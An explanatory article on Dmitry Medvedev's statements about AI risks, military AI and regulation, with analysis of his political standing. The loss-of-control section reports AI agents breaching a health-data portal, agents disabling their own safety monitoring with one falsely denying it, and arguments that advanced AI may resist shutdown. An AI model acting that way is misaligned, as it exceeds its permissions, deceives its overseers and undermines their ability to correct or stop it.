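# Dmitry Medvedev on the dangers of artificial intelligence, AI weapons and regulation

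## Who Dmitry Medvedev is and how his statements are read

Dmitry Medvedev, born in Leningrad in 1965, is a Russian lawyer and politician who was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 and has been deputy chair of its Security Council since 2020. He has spoken and written about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2021, most often in 2026. He has warned of industrial accidents, mass unemployment, systems that escape human control and weapons that kill without a human decision. He also accuses American technology companies of using AI to dominate poorer countries.

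Most of Medvedev's statements on AI reach the outside world through two state news agencies, TASS and RIA Novosti, whose reports on him are mostly quotation. The reports are a fair guide to what he said, but they are little help in judging whether he meant it or whether anyone in the Russian government acts on it. His job title also makes him sound more powerful than he probably is.

### His offices and what they let him do

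Medvedev succeeded Vladimir Putin as president on 7 May 2008 and handed the office back to him on 7 May 2012. He then served as prime minister until January 2020. He has chaired United Russia, the ruling party, since May 2012, and has been deputy chair of Russia's Security Council since 16 January 2020. According to Meduza's *Mikhail Mishustin formally appointed Russia’s prime minister* (2020), Putin signed one order that day appointing a new prime minister and another creating the deputy chair's post for Medvedev.

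The Security Council of Russia (no relation to the UN body) advises the president and coordinates security policy. Under the 2010 federal law *О безопасности* ("On Security"), it is a consultative body that the president forms and chairs. The president also appoints the deputy chair, can dismiss him, and sets his powers. The council's secretary, who is responsible for getting its work done, answers directly to the president.

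Putin specified the deputy chair's powers by decree in March 2020. According to the Russia specialist Mark Galeotti (2020), in *Medvedev’s Security Council Role Makes Him And it More Interesting*, Medvedev would have a part in foreign policy, prepare an annual report on national security, monitor whether officials carry out presidential instructions, and hold planning meetings with other members. Galeotti found it more telling that Medvedev could also appoint officials, including the council's first deputy secretary. In his view, the council's formal meetings are mostly scripted and the real power lies in the secretariat, which the hardliner Nikolai Patrushev had run since 2008. Medvedev might have used his appointments to build a team there.

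It doesn't seem to have worked out that way. Andrey Pertsev (2023), in *‘Everything he does is meant to avoid suspicion’*, a profile for the independent Russian outlet Meduza, cited two sources close to the Kremlin who said that Patrushev still held the real power in the council and that Medvedev had an auxiliary role. (Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, has since replaced Patrushev as secretary.) Medvedev did keep regular access to Putin, which counts for a lot in that system. His party post also gave him little power. Other politicians' allies held the positions that mattered, and in June 2021 Putin told him he would not be on United Russia's list for the parliamentary election, which ended his hopes of becoming speaker.

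In December 2022 Putin made Medvedev first deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversees arms production and which Putin chairs. Meduza's *Putin creates new position for Medvedev* (2022) explained that the holder can call meetings and set up councils and working groups. A source close to the government told Pertsev that the job forced Russia's elites to take Medvedev more into account, but gave him no new "real authority".

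Medvedev can bring officials together, put AI on their agenda and ask them for proposals. He cannot pass laws, which is parliament's job, or settle policy, which is Putin's.

### The modernizer

Medvedev's interest in technology is much older than his reputation as a hawk. Galeotti, in *Dmitry Medvedev and the weakness of Putin’s Kremlin*, remembers him as a technocrat president "in love with his Western iPhone and iPad". On 10 September 2009 Medvedev published an article, "Go, Russia!", attacking the country's dependence on raw materials, its chronic corruption, and the habit of waiting for the state to solve every problem. His modernization programme focused on energy efficiency, nuclear technology, space and telecommunications, medicine, and information technology; AI was not yet a separate item. That November he told parliament that the country needed "comprehensive modernization" and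 democratic institutions. Meduza's *Fifteen years ago, Dmitry Medvedev called for a free-thinking, future-focused Russia* (2024) compared that speech with his wartime posts.

The showpiece was Skolkovo, a state-backed technology centre near Moscow that he launched in 2010 to attract start-ups, foreign companies and researchers.

The programme fell short of its main aim. Oil and gas still supplied about half of federal revenue in 2012, the year he left the presidency, though high oil prices were a large part of the reason. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped to found Skolkovo's university, ended the partnership in February 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Judgements of the programme's political half are harsher. The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Doesn’t Matter. Stop Acting Like He Does* (2025), a very hostile opinion article, argues that as prime minister he steadily eroded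 the freedoms he had praised as president.

Skolkovo survives, and Medvedev chairs its foundation's board of trustees. In TASS's *Russia is actively using AI in military technologies*, he estimated ("I think") that it had about 300 AI companies, but the number of companies is weak evidence of what they have built. Sergei Dobrynin (2025) was more pessimistic in his headline, *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company). Medvedev's ambitions now sound modest. In an interview covered in TASS's *Medvedev highlights Russia's push to compete in AI 'race,' create generative AI*, he said the important thing in the AI race is "to not lag too far behind".

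### His language after February 2022

*Dmitry Medvedev and all the president's hawks* (Vock, 2022) records that Medvedev opened a Telegram account nineteen days into the invasion of Ukraine. Many in the West had taken him for a liberal, but he began to write like nobody else in the Russian leadership. According to *Medvedev escalates anti-Ukrainian rhetoric* (2022), published by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW), a Polish research institute, one of his texts from that spring called for the forced re-education of Ukrainians and hinted, barely disguised, at assassinating their leaders. A year later he mused about a hypersonic missile hitting the courthouse of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In the summer of 2025, Donald Trump announced that he was positioning two American nuclear submarines in response to Medvedev's statements.

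The change is less complete on AI. In June 2021 he wanted Russia to take a larger part in international discussions of AI, and TASS quoted him listing the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the G20 as places to do it. By 16 November 2026 he was calling AI the American technology giants' new tool for dominating the peoples of the global South and East, according to RIA Novosti's *Медведев объяснил интерес неоколониалистов к распространению ИИ* (2026). He was speaking to the general assembly of "For the Freedom of Nations!", an international movement that United Russia helped to set up. Six days earlier he had written about AI in schools and made only the mild request that it not block independent thinking or creativity, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Медведев призвал создать условия для интеграции ИИ в образование* (2026). His harshness seems to depend a good deal on his audience.

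He publishes his statements on several platforms. The schools remark appeared on MAX, a Russian messaging platform. In September 2026 he published a post on AI and the end of the world. Lenta.ru's *Опасность ИИ* (2026) took it from Telegram, and Govorit Moskva's *Дмитрий Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ* took it from MAX. TASS's *Medvedev sounds alarm on AI’s potential in biological weapons creation* covered a warning he posted on the social network VKontakte. He makes longer arguments in magazine articles, such as the March 2026 piece in *Expert* that TASS's *Breakthrough innovations, new threats to humanity* summarized.

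The rest are spoken remarks. In June 2026 he called for lawyers and legislators to regulate AI (RIA Novosti, *Сфера ИИ должна быть юридически отрегулирована, заявил Медведев*, 2026) and said AI may one day teach people, which he called a philosophical problem (RIA Novosti, *Медведев допустил, что в будущем ИИ будет учить людей*, 2026). In August he talked to participants in a new media festival about AI escaping control (RIA Novosti, *Медведев предупредил о рисках утраты контроля над ИИ*, 2026). In October he asked the standing committee of "For the Freedom of Nations!" for transparent international rules on AI (RIA Novosti, *Медведев указал на необходимость выработки правил использования ИИ*, 2026).

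### What analysts make of him

Some analysts treat Medvedev as a channel for the Kremlin. Charter 97 (2025), a Belarusian news site, reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes he does not decide foreign policy but that his statements are likely part of a coordinated information effort. The institute was responding to Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, who had said that Russian officials hold differing views and that Putin sets foreign policy. The institute countered that Putin and others close to him have also made nuclear threats. The Washington Times (2023) drew a similar conclusion because TASS displayed Medvedev's comments prominently on its homepage.

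Pertsev has better evidence than either. Two employees of state-owned or pro-government outlets told him that Putin's administration had "strongly recommended" that they follow Medvedev's posts and turn them into news, ideally several articles from each post. If that is right, the Kremlin wants Russians to hear him. It doesn't follow that the Kremlin writes the posts. Pertsev's sources said that Medvedev at least edits them and writes some entirely himself. Heavy state media coverage of his remarks on AI is therefore poor evidence that they carry weight in policy, since editors may have instructions to cover whatever he posts.

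Other writers explain his statements by his own political position. Vock thought Medvedev had decided that rabid nationalism was the way to get ahead. Galeotti, writing in 2023, saw a former dove trying to convince the hawks that he was one of them, with no sign of success. The timing fits, since according to two of Pertsev's sources, Medvedev watched Putin humiliate the advocates of dialogue with the West at a Security Council meeting on the eve of the invasion, and concluded that he had better be careful in case anyone brought up his liberal past. The political scientist Nikolai Petrov told Pertsev that Medvedev would otherwise have been the natural figurehead for an opposition within the elite. This is probably the most persuasive account of why he goes further than his colleagues, but it relies on anonymous sources, and self-protection can explain almost anything a politician says.

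Others read his statements as provocation, either for its own sake or for effect. Pertsev's contacts in pro-Kremlin media guessed that the point was to make Putin look restrained by comparison, but sources close to the Kremlin denied this. OSW read the 2022 text as both a sign of the Kremlin's frustration with the course of the war and an attempt to rally Russians behind it. The Moscow Times article dismisses the posts as "online theatrics" and advises readers to ignore them, but it opens with Trump's submarines, which suggests that the posts can have consequences.

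The Kremlin prefers to say that Medvedev speaks for himself. Pertsev's sources there said that the leadership regards the posts as his opinion and sees no reason to take the threats seriously. They added that Putin agrees with many of the posts, which makes Medvedev's views harder to separate from the Kremlin's. These accounts can all be partly true. The evidence best fits the view that Medvedev writes to protect his own standing and that the Kremlin spreads the posts because it finds them useful.

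Nearly all of this commentary starts from Ukraine and nuclear weapons. One exception concerns a Telegram post of May 2024 about Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Medvedev complained that its chatbot would not say where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera, the Ukrainian nationalist, and that it had given him the distance from Kyiv to the Russian city of Belgorod once and then refused to repeat it. He wrote that this gave grounds for regarding Yandex's managers as "foreign agents", a legal label that Russia uses against critics. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* took the post as a threat to the company's Russian managers and investors, days after a Russian consortium had taken ownership. The Bell suggested that staying in Russia after the invasion might no longer be enough to protect them. Medvedev objected that the chatbot was too cautious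 about politics, and he did not raise the dangers of AI.

The setting of Medvedev's other remarks on AI is a reasonable first guide to how much they matter. TASS's *Medvedev calls to think about possibly banning certain forms of AI* reported that in June 2021 he told officials to work out a position on possible bans. He was using the powers of his office then, which he does not do when he jokes on Telegram.

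### Terms and main statements

Russian reports often use "neural networks" where English speakers would say "AI". Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Medvedev said in February 2026 that fewer countries have modern generative AI systems than have nuclear weapons. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack.

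Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, as people and companies do. Sovereign AI is AI that a state builds and runs with its own models, data and computing power. Medvedev uses "neocolonialism" to mean Western control of poorer countries through technology, data and companies instead of direct rule.

The table has no statements between June 2021 and May 2024, a gap that may reflect what the press reported as much as what he said. TASS gave no year for the statements of 4 December and 30 September, but its story numbers suggest 2024 and 2025 respectively.

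| Date | Venue | Subject | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2021 | Meeting on AI and national interests | Possible bans, ethics, international talks | TASS |
| May 2024 | Telegram | Yandex chatbot's silence on political questions | The Bell |
| 4 December 2024 (probable year) | VKontakte, after a Security Council commission met | AI and biological weapons | TASS |
| 30 September 2025 (probable year) | Public remarks on AI in Russia | Civilian and military uses, human control | TASS |
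| 2 February 2026 | Interview with TASS, Reuters and the Wargonzo project | The AI race | TASS |
| March 2026 | Article in *Expert* | Accidents, jobs, superintelligence, autonomous weapons | TASS |
| 24 June 2026 | St Petersburg | Need for AI laws | RIA Novosti |
| 28 August 2026 | Meeting with new media festival participants | Loss of control | RIA Novosti |
| 14 September 2026 | Telegram and MAX | AI and the end of the world | Lenta.ru |
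| 26 October 2026 | Standing committee, "For the Freedom of Nations!" | International rules | RIA Novosti |
| 10 November 2026 | MAX, after a meeting on science and education | AI in schools and universities | RIA Novosti |
| 16 November 2026 | General assembly, "For the Freedom of Nations!" | American companies and neocolonialism | RIA Novosti |

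## Accidents, job losses and loss of control

Besides the dangers of AI weapons, Medvedev has warned that AI could cause industrial disasters, put millions of people out of work and escape human control. He argues well about disasters but is less convincing on jobs and loss of control. His tone on loss of control varies a lot from month to month.

He covered all of this in the *Expert* article, which TASS summarized on 12 March 2026. AI comes last in a long list of threats, after space infrastructure, American laboratories and drones. The common theme is that technology has changed faster than people were ready for. Medvedev wrote that progress means making deals with the power that "eternally wills evil and eternally works good", which is roughly how the devil describes himself in Goethe's *Faust*. He had "serious doubts" that innovation would keep bringing prosperity for the rest of the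 century. TASS reduced the article to a list of short statements, so his conclusions are clearer than his reasons in the summary.

### Accidents

In *Expert*, Medvedev wrote that handing AI control of large production sites that use critical technologies "carries global risks", much greater than the threat from hackers. He may have been thinking that a hacker who wants to do damage has to break in, while the program that runs a plant already has access to everything and can do harm through an ordinary mistake, which passwords can't prevent. The two risks can also combine, because a hacker who gets into such a plant may be able to take over the program.

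He gave examples six months later, in a post called "On AI and the end of the world". He wrote that a program using advanced AI to manage a big factory or a transport hub might make aircraft collide in mid-air or destroy a nuclear power station. According to Life.ru's *Медведев объяснил, чего действительно стоит бояться в эпоху ИИ* (2026), he considered such systems particularly dangerous when nobody can quickly stop a wrong decision.

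The only assumptions in this argument are that an operator puts an AI in charge of something dangerous, the AI makes a mistake, and the people nearby are too slow or too poorly informed to catch it. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than people or want anything, and software much cruder than today's could cause such an accident. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can therefore accept the argument. The obvious precaution is to keep people able to step in.

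Medvedev says less about how AI compares with the people it would replace. Human air traffic controllers and reactor operators make fatal mistakes too, and an AI that made fewer would save lives even if it occasionally caused a crash. He touched on this comparison on 1 May 2026 when speaking to staff at the Almazov medical research centre in St Petersburg. According to TASS's *Prominent politician says Musk's pessimism regarding AI not shared in Russia*, he said that a doctor and an AI can equally get a diagnosis wrong, but that humans have the final say.

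That rule suits a hospital, where a doctor usually has time to look at a scan again, much better than it suits his own examples. Two aircraft on a collision course may leave only seconds to act, and a supervisor who has watched the system get everything right for months may have stopped paying attention. The final say is useful only if the person who has it also has the time, the information and a working off switch. Medvedev did not say how he would guarantee any of these.

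### Unemployment

According to TASS's paraphrase, Medvedev expected AI and the automation of routine tasks to eliminate many professions. He wrote that AI threatens the work of millions and could lead to "exponential growth in unemployment" and break up international chains of labour. He didn't say which countries would suffer if those chains broke up, but presumably they would be ones that do office work for foreign companies.

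He also said "elite professions such as traders and financial analysts" were at risk of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with his point about routine tasks. Either much of a trader's work is routine or AI can now do work that isn't, and he may well believe both. If AI can do non-routine work, far more jobs are exposed than his explanation implies.

His evidence is thin. He wrote that AI is "just as effective as real crypto investors" at making a portfolio grow. Cryptocurrency prices swing so widely that an amateur can do very well for a year, so matching crypto investors doesn't show that an AI can do the job of a bank's equity analyst. The word "exponential" also doesn't mean much without a starting figure or a rate.

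Of the elite professions he named, analysts look more exposed than traders, judging by two later articles in the same magazine. *Expert*'s *Как устроены торговые роботы на бирже и чем ИИ поможет инвесторам* (2026) explains that trading robots buy and sell according to a built-in model and can lose money when the market starts to behave differently. AI can now go through companies' accounts and past prices for traders, and the magazine expected the number of trades involving AI to rise in both the United States and Russia. Reading accounts is a large part of junior analysts' work, while traders for now seem to be getting a new tool.

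Sergei Markov, an AI expert at Sber, is more optimistic than Medvedev about the labour market as a whole. In *Грозит ли ИИ горем от ума* (Markov, 2026), he argues that AI will force people in a number of professions to retrain but will never make human intelligence obsolete, just as digital photography didn't kill painting. But most people who developed film for a living had to find other work, so the analogy is less reassuring than he intends. Sber, a state-controlled bank, also develops and sells AI, which gives it a reason to play down job losses. Still, Markov is probably right that losing a profession is different from losing all prospect of work, and Medvedev moves from one to the other without an argument.

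### Superintelligence and Asimov's laws

Medvedev wrote that a superintelligence is "not at all obliged" to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, because it will owe its origin "not to humans, but to itself". Asimov, an American science fiction writer, gave these laws to the robots in his stories in the 1940s. Under them, a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

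He seems to picture AI repeatedly designing better AI until the result is a system that no person built. Some people who make AI share this worry. Evan Hubinger leads research at the American company Anthropic on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that he was worried the technology might soon develop and improve itself to a dangerous point, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relayed a BBC report.

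The weak point is Medvedev's "because". The systems that people build today don't reliably obey Asimov's laws either. Developers train them towards the behaviour they want and then test whether the training worked. A system that AI designed could inherit good behaviour from its human-made ancestors, and one that people designed could turn out badly. If anything, Medvedev's version is too reassuring, since it suggests that people are safe as long as they do the building themselves. (Asimov is an odd source of comfort in any case. Many of his stories are about the laws going wrong.)

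Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has a better argument for the same fear. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, he argues that as AI becomes more capable, the strategy of controlling it may stop working, and systems that act on their own will try to survive and gain more control. ForkLog objects that it's unclear who would give a neural network a "will to live", or why. The usual answer is that nobody has to, because being switched off would make a system fail at almost any goal, which gives even a system that people built a reason to avoid it. Vesti.ru's *Медведев рассказал о катастрофе, которую может спровоцировать ИИ* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said a sufficiently advanced model could resist commands to shut down.

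### Bots that nobody asked for

By August Medvedev was describing loss of control as something that had already begun. On 28 August he told participants in the new media festival that everyone was writing about it and that "there are examples". He said AI was joining up with its "possible partners" and making bots to break into companies' security systems, although nobody had given it that task. He added that one could sketch an apocalyptic scenario from this. In the long passage RIA Novosti quoted, he named no company, AI model or date. He also called AI a field that people can't yet fathom, and predicted many surprises in the coming years, some of them pleasant.

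Such incidents do happen. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian portal for public health insurance data. This resembles Medvedev's story, but he is unlikely to have had it in mind, because Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that even the Australian government didn't hear of it until September.

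Later disclosures suggest a more ordinary explanation than machines conspiring. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that is too persistent can do as much damage as one that rebels. Medvedev was therefore right that AI systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for. There is much less evidence for his "possible partners", and he didn't say whether he meant other AI systems or people.

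### "On AI and the end of the world"

Medvedev published this post on 14 September 2026, after a week of alarming news about AI. Korabelov.info reported in *AI could destroy humanity* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risks of superintelligent systems. Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, but called the risk from existing models low. Forlini complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

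The post reads like a reply to people such as these. Medvedev granted that fears of AI escaping control have some basis, Moskva 24 (2026) reported. But he accused developers of being disingenuous. He wrote that they aren't afraid for "Sapiens", or that an AI grown insolent with its own power will destroy humanity, a prospect he called "quite hazy". He said a colossal accident can certainly happen, and that people will then come for the developers. In the passage Vesti.ru quoted, he imagined lawsuits for many billions, or a mob splattering the developers' brains on a wall.

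Medvedev thought it would make sense for countries to agree on how to use AI, but that corporate greed ruled this out. In his view, that left only the mercy of the victor. Lenta.ru quoted him as writing that, with luck, the clever creature people have made will take pity on its parents.

Editors drew different messages from this. Lenta.ru led with the fears being real, RT's *Медведев назвал туманной перспективу конца света из-за ИИ* (2026) led with the end of the world being a hazy prospect, and Life.ru assured readers that it was still a long way off. Vesti.ru ran one story about the disaster at 8:39 and another seventeen minutes later about having to hope for AI's mercy. This coverage looks very much like a response to the request Pertsev's media contacts had described, which was to get several articles out of each post.

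Medvedev can reasonably rank accidents as more likely than extinction. That ranking is compatible with Hubinger's low estimate for current models and with Hinton's estimate, reported by ForkLog, of a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years. But a less likely disaster can still deserve more worry. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, far more than any mid-air collision would cause. Medvedev didn't put a number on "hazy", so it's hard to tell how much he disagrees with the people he was mocking.

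The ending is harder to defend, because hoping for the victor's mercy assumes that AI has won, which is close to the outcome he had just dismissed. The ending would be consistent if he expects AI to take over and is unsure only whether it will kill anyone, but nothing else in the post suggests this. It also conflicts with the *Expert* article, because he wrote in March that a superintelligence would owe its origin to itself but in September referred to its parents.

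He was quite possibly joking. The Russian word he used for "with luck", *авось*, is the stock expression for trusting to chance when one should have planned. As advice, though, the ending doesn't follow from his argument. If the most likely harm is an accident at a power station, the government responsible for that station can refuse to let AI run it, whatever American companies or other governments do.

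His charge about motives has some merit. Lawsuits could ruin a company whose software destroyed a nuclear plant, but nobody would be left to sue if it caused human extinction. A firm that cared only about its own survival would therefore put more effort into avoiding the lawsuits than into preventing extinction. Outsiders can't easily tell from a public statement which of the two worries a chief executive more. The part about the mob may have sounded less like a joke to Russian developers, who had seen him threaten Yandex's managers over a chatbot.

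But fear of lawsuits poorly explains why developers talk about extinction at all. A cautious lawyer would tell them to keep quiet, because anyone who later sued them could use their public warning that the product might kill everyone.

The charge also doesn't fit people who have no company to protect. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has kept warning since, and Coxon gave up his job. ForkLog suspects a different motive in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about superintelligence for many years, because he sells books on the subject. That isn't fear of liability either. Medvedev's charge fits Hubinger better, since he still worked at Anthropic when he gave his estimate, though it's hard to see how a personal forecast of more than 10% helps his employer in court. A developer who fears being sued over a disaster may also have good reason to expect the disaster.

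### How far his view changed

Medvedev's earlier statements on AI were mostly about acquiring it, though in December 2024 he warned that it might help create new biological weapons. At an AI event in Skolkovo on 30 September 2025, he insisted that the technology must remain under human control, but competition seemed to interest him more. He said in TASS's *Number of nuclear powers will grow, Medvedev predicts* that countries developing their own generative AI belonged to a "relatively exclusive club" and that it would be wise not to lose that advantage. He expected both the club and the number of nuclear-armed states to grow. According to a Govorit Moskva headline from the same day, he admitted that he uses neural networks himself.

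In 2026 his tone went back and forth. Seven weeks after writing about a superintelligence with no obligations to anyone, he told the Almazov centre's staff that "we don't share" Elon Musk's pessimism. According to TASS, Musk had just said in court, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that AI could pose an existential threat like the one in *The Terminator*. Medvedev brought up rogue bots in August and, seventeen days later, the hazy end of the world.

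This looks like a change of emphasis more than of belief. Someone can consistently think that Russia needs AI, that people should stay in charge of it and that nobody knows where it will lead, and then stress whichever point suits the audience. Medvedev reassured hospital staff but talked to a media audience about bots out of control. The accusation against developers does seem to be new in September 2026. The worry about accidents appears in much the same form in the March article and the September post, and even his cheerful remarks to the hospital staff started from the admission that AI makes mistakes.

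## AI in weapons and military decisions

Medvedev uses his strongest moral language about AI when discussing weapons. In the *Expert* article, he objected to machines deciding who lives and dies. Yet he readily says that Russia uses AI in war. Russian diplomats have also worked hard to stop a treaty that would restrict the weapons he condemned.

### Which weapons he means

A person steers a remotely piloted drone from far away, watching through its camera and deciding what to hit. The drone may contain no AI. An autonomous weapon needs a person only to launch it. Other AI systems advise commanders and do not fire weapons. Such a system might search thousands of aerial photographs and suggest targets, which officers accept or reject.

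Real systems can fall in between. A pilot may choose a target and let software steer the last few hundred metres, and an advisory system is close to an autonomous weapon if tired officers approve whatever it suggests. In *Воевать и числом, и умением*, an article for the same magazine, Kuznetsov (2026) observed that machines are gradually taking over combat tasks without much public notice.

Medvedev talks mostly about drones in general. In February 2026 he said they had irreversibly changed combat and everyone was now trying to catch up, according to TASS's *UAVs totally change combat pattern, no return to past possible — Medvedev*. The *Expert* article covers both drones and autonomous weapons. Medvedev's November 2026 remark about algorithms and strategic decisions comes closest to addressing advice for commanders.

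In the article, Medvedev also expected huge carrier drones to bring hundreds or thousands of light drones to the battlefield soon, according to TASS's *Drone motherships capable of carrying thousands of UAVs coming soon — Medvedev*. He wrote that giving tasks to a whole swarm under a single operator was no longer a problem, thanks partly to better AI. But an operator who spent ten seconds checking each of a thousand targets would need almost three hours. A swarm that size is useful in a fast attack only if the drones choose many of their own targets or the operator approves them in bulk. In the passage TASS summarized, Medvedev treated the single operator as a technical achievement and didn't discuss how much that person would decide.

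### Killing at a distance

Medvedev's moral argument starts with ordinary drones. He wrote that they put the killer so far from the victim that violence becomes "something like a thrilling shooter" (a video game). According to TASS's *Use of drones creates new ethics of war — Medvedev*, he thought this would create the illusion of "clean" and "almost bloodless" conflicts, because participants would no longer feel their own lives were at stake. He expected that they would then use force more readily and that moral responsibility would blur.

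Distance alone can't explain this, because artillery crews have killed people they couldn't see for more than a century, and a drone pilot may watch the victim's last seconds in close-up. The screen may make killing feel like a game, or seeing the victim so closely may make it harder to bear. That is a question for psychologists, and Medvedev referred only to unnamed "experts".

He also didn't say whose threshold for using force would fall. The argument is stronger for governments than for soldiers, because a leader who can send machines risks fewer deaths among the country's own troops. But it fits the war in Ukraine poorly. Russia invaded with tanks and infantry, and people on both sides have kept dying as drones have spread.

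The operators are not safe either. In May 2026 Medvedev told trainees at a military centre that people working with unmanned systems were becoming the "backbone of the military elite", according to OKDiario's *Russia says its new military elite is no longer tanks or pilots* (2026). He also urged them to protect themselves. The advice was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his description of a war whose participants no longer feel in danger. The trainees seem to have heard only his admiration for the operators' skill, though he can admire it and still worry about what the work does to them.

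### A machine without mercy

Medvedev wrote that autonomous weapons lack mercy and compassion and don't possess "(yet!)" consciousness, so letting them decide matters of life and death creates an "eschatological paradox". Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with death, judgement and the end of the world. He probably meant that people are handing a judgement once reserved for God, or at least for other people, to machines that don't understand death.

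This is more a moral objection than a paradox, and there is a good reply to the part about mercy. A soldier may hold fire because the man in front of him is wounded or looks about sixteen. But soldiers also shoot prisoners out of fear or a desire for revenge, and machines feel neither. Whether removing human emotion makes war crueller depends on which happens more often, and Medvedev didn't discuss that. His "yet" doesn't strengthen his objection much either, because a conscious machine could also be merciless.

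The difficulty of assigning responsibility is a better reason for his worry. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack a military truck and enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The software looks for another target and hits an ambulance. The operator never chose the ambulance, the programmer didn't know it existed, and the commander may have believed a person would be in control for the whole flight. Punishing the drone would be pointless. Stanciuc (2026) makes the same point in her headline, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

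But people are still responsible, because someone decided that a drone that has lost its link should look for a new target instead of crashing harmlessly in a field. If the commander knew this and sent it towards a road that ambulances use, he risked other people's lives. If nobody told him, much of the blame belongs to whoever put the weapon into service. In either case, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

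Punishing individuals is the difficult part, because a war crimes conviction generally requires proof of what the person knew or intended. Everyone involved might honestly say they never expected the drone to hit an ambulance. Medvedev wrote that remote warfare was "completely blurring" responsibility. That goes too far even for autonomous weapons, which move the important decisions to an earlier point and make them harder for investigators to find.

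### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia appears to have gone further than this example. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, concluded in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous drone in combat and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The drone, called the V2U, doesn't seem to have a link to an operator.

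CSIS (2026) reported that Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2U drones found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but did find a computer powerful enough to run AI software for recognizing objects and making decisions. In combat, the drones flew through heavily jammed areas, picked their own targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups.

A missing radio is fairly solid evidence, even though Ukraine has an obvious interest in making Russian weapons look reckless. It is stronger evidence than an observer's guess about why a drone turned. CSIS seems right to have kept the word "likely". If its conclusion is correct, nobody can call off a V2U after launch, even if the people who sent it notice a civilian bus on the road.

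Such drones still seem to be a small part of the war. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists described a few cases of drones able to strike independently but no widespread use. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality*, Ruslan Pukhov, who directs a Moscow defence think tank, and Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's General Staff, expected AI to be important in drone warfare but to "likely remain secondary for a long time". Given their positions, neither has an evident reason to play down Russian technology.

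Medvedev has openly said that Russia uses AI for military purposes. When he called for human control of AI in September 2025, he named military technologies among the fields in which Russia uses it, TASS reported. In August 2026 he told the new media festival, "Do we use it? Yes, we do", according to RIA Novosti. He added that other states use it too, and complained that Western AI companies supply targeting data to Russia's enemy, RIA Novosti reported in a separate story. Life.ru noted that he gave no details of the systems or their uses, and recalled that Putin wants Russia's military AI to be as independent of foreign technology as possible and as good as anyone's.

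Medvedev didn't say what he meant by "human control". A V2U would qualify if a person only has to launch the weapon, but a V2U without a radio would not if a person must be able to check the target or stop the attack. This difference is central to the argument over a treaty. Medvedev is also involved in the question himself, through his post on the commission that oversees Russian arms production.

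### Russia's position at the United Nations

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, explained Russia's position in an interview with the news agency Interfax in October 2026. Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper, reported that he rejected efforts by "radically minded" states to ban autonomous weapons immediately. According to Monavista Daily's *Россия выступила против немедленного запрета автономного оружия* (2026), he said that international law already contains many restrictions on warfare and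 he saw insufficient grounds for new ones. He also objected to the Western idea of "responsible" military AI, which he thought imposed rules convenient only for the states promoting it.

By then, Russia and the United States had already removed requirements for human control from the draft rules during the talks, the Washington Post reported in September. The deleted passages had required military AI to work predictably and reliably, and a person to check targets chosen by algorithms before an attack. Boyko (2026) relayed the report in *Военный эксперт Коротченко*, an article in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper.

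A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held it up on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). RT reported the same day that Russia considered further limits on autonomous weapons premature. About 100 states supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

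In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described a draft from about two in the morning on the last night of talks that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

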